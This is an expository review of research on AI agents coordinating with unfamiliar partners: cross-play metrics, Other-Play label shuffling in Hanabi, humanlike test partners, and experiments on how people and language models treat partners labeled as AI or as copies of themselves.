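
A foreign teammate, one that took no part in an agent's training, reveals how much the agent's success depends on its usual partners. It doesn't reveal whether the agent treats that teammate as an outsider, since two capable players can fail together just because their habits differ. A researcher has to test the same teammate in both teams' colors to separate these causes.

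### Replacing one player

*Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) challenged researchers to build agents that can work with teammates they have never met, a skill now called ad hoc teamwork. One of its examples is pick-up soccer, where a good player can join a group of strangers in a foreign country, notice that nobody is in goal and take that position.

The test compares two agents as newcomers. A researcher draws a random team that can already do the task to a minimum standard, replaces one member with the first agent and records the score, then repeats the task with the second agent in the same place. After many tasks and teams, the agent with the higher total score is the better newcomer. Without the minimum standard, a low score might be due to the other players.

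The same replacement can measure how much worse a team performs when a stranger takes over from a familiar partner. The stranger can be an agent from another training run, a scripted program or a person. Results with a script are the easiest to interpret, because the researcher decides exactly what the script does. A person is more realistic but may change how she plays during the test.

The cheapest version is cross-play. Researchers train the same kind of agent several times from different random starting weights, then pair agents from different runs. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, define the score for runs A and B of a two-player game as

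cross-play = ½ × (score of A's player 1 with B's player 2 + score of B's player 1 with A's player 2)

A self-play score measures how well agents do with the partners they trained with. If the average self-play score is much higher than the average cross-play score, the agents rely on habits that only their own partners share.

Agents from two runs of the same program might be less foreign to each other than agents from two companies. Wolski and colleagues tested this by writing 22 versions of one training program that differed in details such as the number of network layers. They discarded 11 versions whose agents played badly even with their own partners. Among the rest, strangers from the same version averaged 4.89 points in the cooperative game Yokai, and strangers from different versions averaged 4.85. The differences in code hardly mattered, at least for this game and training method.

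### Different habits can look like rejection

Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, had pairs of language model agents solve mazes. Each agent's map hid about half the squares, and both had to agree on every move. In one attempt, the first agent gave coordinates as row then column, but the second read them as column then row. The start was at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5), which are the same in either order, so the mismatch wasn't obvious. Both agents were copies of grok-3, so this failure wasn't caused by belonging to different groups.

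Almost all of the 32 models in the study did worse when paired with a copy of themselves than when working alone with both maps. Some of the loss in any team therefore comes from having to communicate, so researchers should compare a model's performance with a stranger to its performance with a familiar partner, not to its performance alone.

Some models also seemed to work better with partners from their own family. Gemini-2.5-flash-lite gained nothing from working with the stronger gpt-4.1, but did well with gemini-2.5-flash. This could be in-group favoritism, or models from one developer could describe mazes in similar ways. The comparison can't separate these explanations because changing the partner changes both its family and its habits.

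The effect of speaking order suggests that habits matter. On a scale where 1 means reaching the goal, gpt-4.1-mini and o3 averaged 0.77 when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when gpt-4.1-mini did. O3 tended to begin by spelling out a coordinate system, which its partner then adopted. The same two models were paired in both cases, so at least part of the difficulty came from how the conversation began.

Caution toward strangers can also be sensible. Du and colleagues point out that in mixed-motive games, a stranger may not share the agent's goal, so the agent has to cooperate with willing partners without letting others exploit it. A task in which everyone receives the same reward removes this reason for caution.

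### The same stranger in two colors

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a team scores 100 with its usual partner, 60 with a stranger in the team's own color, and 35 with the same stranger in the other color.

| Partner | Team's own color | Other color |
|---|---|---|
| Usual partner | 100 | Not tested |
| Stranger | 60 | 35 |

Unfamiliarity accounts for a loss of 100 − 60 = 40 points, and the marker accounts for another 60 − 35 = 25. A researcher who tested the stranger only in the other color would find a loss of 65 points and couldn't tell how much of it came from each.

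The empty cell, for the usual partner in the other color, could change the interpretation. If that score is 75, the marker lowers the score by 25 points whoever wears it. If it stays at 100, color affects only how the team treats strangers, perhaps because the agent recognizes its old partner from the way it plays. As in the two-by-two test, one average can't describe both cases.

A team score also depends on both players' choices. If the stranger trained in games with team colors, it may pass less often to a teammate whose color no longer matches its own. The score would then fall by 25 even if the agent under test treated the stranger as before. Researchers can avoid this by using a scripted stranger that ignores color, or by recording each player's actions separately.

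The task must also leave strangers some chance of success. If the team scored only 3 points with a stranger in its own color, switching the stranger to the other color could lower the score by at most 3 points, however prejudiced the agent was. The test also needs more than one stranger. Wolski and colleagues found that cross-play scores tended to form separate clusters rather than spread evenly around an average, so a single pairing could easily be unrepresentative.

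### Training with shuffled labels

*“Other-Play” for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method that prevents agents from forming habits based on arbitrary labels. In zero-shot coordination, agents that trained separately must work together the first time they meet. Unlike in ad hoc teamwork generally, the designers can agree beforehand on a training method, but not on what the agents will do.

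In the simplest example, two players each choose one of ten levers without communicating. If they choose the same lever, both receive its payoff, and otherwise they receive nothing. Nine levers have a payoff of 1, and the tenth has a payoff of 0.9. Agents that train together soon settle on one of the nine better levers and receive 1, but agents from another run probably settle on a different one. When agents from different runs are paired, they match about one time in nine, for an average payoff of 0.11. They would receive 0.9 if both chose the tenth lever, which is the only one they can single out without a label.

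Ordinary self-play looks for the policies that maximize J(π₁, π₂), the expected total reward when player 1 uses policy π₁ and player 2 uses π₂. Other-Play instead maximizes

average over φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

where φ is a random relabeling that leaves the game itself unchanged. In the lever game, φ can shuffle the nine levers that pay 1 but can't move the tenth. If the policy is "pull lever 3", the partner's lever 3 could be any of the nine, so the average reward is 1/9. If the policy is "pull the 0.9 lever", the reward is always 0.9. In 30 training runs, Other-Play agents chose the 0.9 lever and coordinated with strangers, while self-play agents earned 1 in training and failed with strangers.

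The method is a form of domain randomization, in which developers vary an irrelevant feature, such as the camera angle, so that a network learns to ignore it. Here that feature is how the partner labels things.

### Swapping colors in Hanabi

Hu and colleagues then turned to Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can see each other's cards but not their own. Players use a limited supply of hints to point out cards of a particular color or number. Together they try to build five stacks, one for each color, for a maximum of 25 points.

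Agents that train together can turn hints into a secret code. In one pair of separately trained agents, the first used a hint about the fifth color to signal discarding the first card, but the second took it as a signal to play the second card. The five colors are interchangeable under the rules, so Other-Play can relabel them in 120 ways. In each training game, each player gets its own random relabeling, so a hint that one player gives as "blue" may reach the other as "green". The relabelings have to be separate because a code based on blue would still work if both players' colors changed in the same way.

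The researchers trained 12 agents with each of four methods, starting from an algorithm called SAD. Some agents also had to predict whether their own cards were safe to play.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 21.45 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 8.61 |
| SAD with the extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 6.44 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 | 1.99 |

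All four methods scored nearly the same with familiar partners, so those scores didn't predict how well agents would play with strangers. Shuffling the colors raised cross-play scores by almost 13 points without lowering self-play scores. The extra task alone raised cross-play scores by about 15 points, apparently by encouraging agents to rely on what the hints revealed about the cards. Arbitrary color codes were therefore a major cause of failure, but the extra task could discourage them without shuffling.

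Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 people from a board game club, who each played one game with their best Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. People averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The Other-Play agent did better in 15 of 20 comparisons with the same deck and tied in two. But it still scored far less with people than with other agents, although nothing marked either side as an outsider.

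### What shuffling can't remove

Shuffling colors breaks only the conventions that depend on a particular color. One Other-Play agent used a hint about any color to mean "play your fifth card". This code works however the colors are relabeled, but an unfamiliar partner wouldn't understand it.

An agent's favoritism toward its own color could persist for the same reason. Swapping red and blue for everyone breaks the rule "help red players" but, as in the label-swap tests, not the rule "help players of my color." Designers would have to recolor each player independently to break the second rule.

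Designers could repaint players before every episode of Köster and colleagues' resource game, because color has no part in its rules. Agents would then have equal experience of both colors, much like the mixed contact that reduced their bias. In Capture the Flag, however, players need color to recognize their own side. Designers can randomize which color each team wears, but if they repainted players individually, an agent with one teammate, two opponents and nothing else to go by would pick out its teammate one time in three.

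Designers can sometimes hide a partner's appearance without losing anything important. *Robots that Collaborate* (2026) trains a robot alongside a person, but the robot must later work with another robot. The paper hides the person in the training images by blurring that area or filling it with random colors or a generated picture. Skin and clothing then become unreliable cues, which gives the robot more reason to attend to the objects it is handling.

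Other-Play also needs someone to specify which relabelings leave the game unchanged. This is easy for Hanabi's colors, but finding such symmetries is computationally hard in general, as Cui, Hu and colleagues note in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022). They avoided the problem by training a series of agents, each learning to respond to the one before it, and obtained competitive results.

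In *Expected Return Symmetries*, Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025) learned useful relabelings from play. They looked for changes that keep a policy's expected reward the same, which can include more than the game's exact symmetries. The method significantly improved coordination between strangers, but it still failed in a game with only two levers.

Even a complete list of symmetries may not be enough for players to coordinate. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, describe a lever game with two rounds. After choosing the same lever in the first round, the players can succeed again if both repeat their choice or both switch. Each plan is optimal under Other-Play because neither depends on a lever's label, but a player that repeats will fail with one that switches.

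### Strangers who play like people

Habits remain a major obstacle with humanlike partners. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, built such partners for Hanabi. They trained networks to imitate more than 100,000 two-player games from an online community, then improved them with reinforcement learning that kept them close to human play. The table gives average two-player scores with these partners, counting a game as zero if the team makes three mistakes.

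| Agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| Humanlike partners with each other | 22.76 |
| Off-Belief Learning | 21.04 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 |
| Ordinary self-play | 10.16 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with the community's conventions explained | 9.91 |
| DeepSeek-R1, without them | 5.43 |

Off-Belief Learning, which discourages agents from reading secret codes into each other's moves, came close to the humanlike partners' own score without using any human games. Other-Play did much worse on average. Its median was 19, but some very bad games pulled the average down, as one would expect if a few misunderstandings can end a game.

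DeepSeek-R1, a language model, provides a more direct test of the importance of habits. Explaining the community's conventions to the model nearly doubled its average score with the same partners. In three-player games, however, the explanation raised the score only from 14.38 to 14.62. DeepSeek-R1 also played only 100 games, compared with 1,000 for the other agents.

Working with an unfamiliar partner can be harder in an unfamiliar place. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained agents with many partners across many computer-generated layouts. In a foraging game with new partners and new goal locations, an agent that had trained across layouts but only with itself scored about half as much as an agent trained with both kinds of variety. They also had 73 people play Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game,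 with six kinds of agent. People scored highest with the agent trained on varied partners and layouts, although it had never trained on the kitchens in the test.

Tests with people are important because cross-play scores may not predict how well an agent works with them. According to *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026), researchers rarely check whether the agents that rank highest in cross-play also work best with people. The paper's own study, with 100 participants, was still being planned.

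### Changing only the stranger's label

None of these coordination experiments tests the same unfamiliar partner under two labels. Studies that vary the label separately from the partner mostly test how people treat a partner labeled as an AI, and "AI" isn't an arbitrary label.

In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had groups of three divide 12 points in each of ten rounds. Any two players could make a deal and leave out the third. All 2,234 participants were human, but some were presented to the others as AI. In mixed groups, those players earned about 18% less than players presented as human. About 71% of the gap came from worse terms in the deals they made, and the rest from being left out more often.

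Participants didn't know which label their opponents saw for them, so those labeled as AI presumably still thought of themselves as human. They too offered less to opponents labeled as AI (2.58 points) than to those labeled as human (3.23). The earnings gap changed little over ten rounds with the same partners. The label therefore mattered even though humans made every decision, but participants may have offered less because they expected an AI to accept less, rather than because they favored their own kind.

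In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) varied the partner's behavior as well as its label. Each group had three people and a bot, which they described as either human or AI. In every round, each player could put up to 100 tokens into a shared pot. The bot always gave everything, always gave nothing or matched the group's previous average. Among 236 participants, the label had no detectable effect on contributions, and a statistical test indicated that any effect was smaller than 5 tokens.

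People had little chance to discriminate in this game, though. They saw only the group's total, and any contribution benefited everyone, so nobody could reward or punish the bot alone. The bot's strategy also made little difference. In Godazgar and colleagues' game, by contrast, players could see each opponent's label and decide how much to offer that person.

In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick with Qwen3, in a 20-round game where each model could contribute up to 10 points per round. Some prompts described the partner as "another AI agent", while others falsely told each model that it was playing against itself. The false label changed average contributions by up to about 4 points. It generally led models other than Llama 4 to contribute less when instructed to serve the common good, and more when instructed to be selfish.

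Both models in a pair received the false name, so in later rounds each was also responding to changes in how the other played. But most of the models already differed by 2 to 3 points in the first round, before they had seen each other play. The effect depended heavily on the prompt, however. When Long and Teplica reworded the instructions and stopped repeating the partner's name and asking for reasons, the largest change in average contributions was about 1.3 points.

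Another test used groups of four real copies. When instructed to serve the common good, Claude Sonnet 4 gave up to 2.5 points more if it knew that the others were copies. Under the same style of prompt, it had given slightly less on average to a partner falsely described as a copy. The real copies may have responded to each other differently, but the groups were also larger, so the comparison can't isolate the partner's effect.
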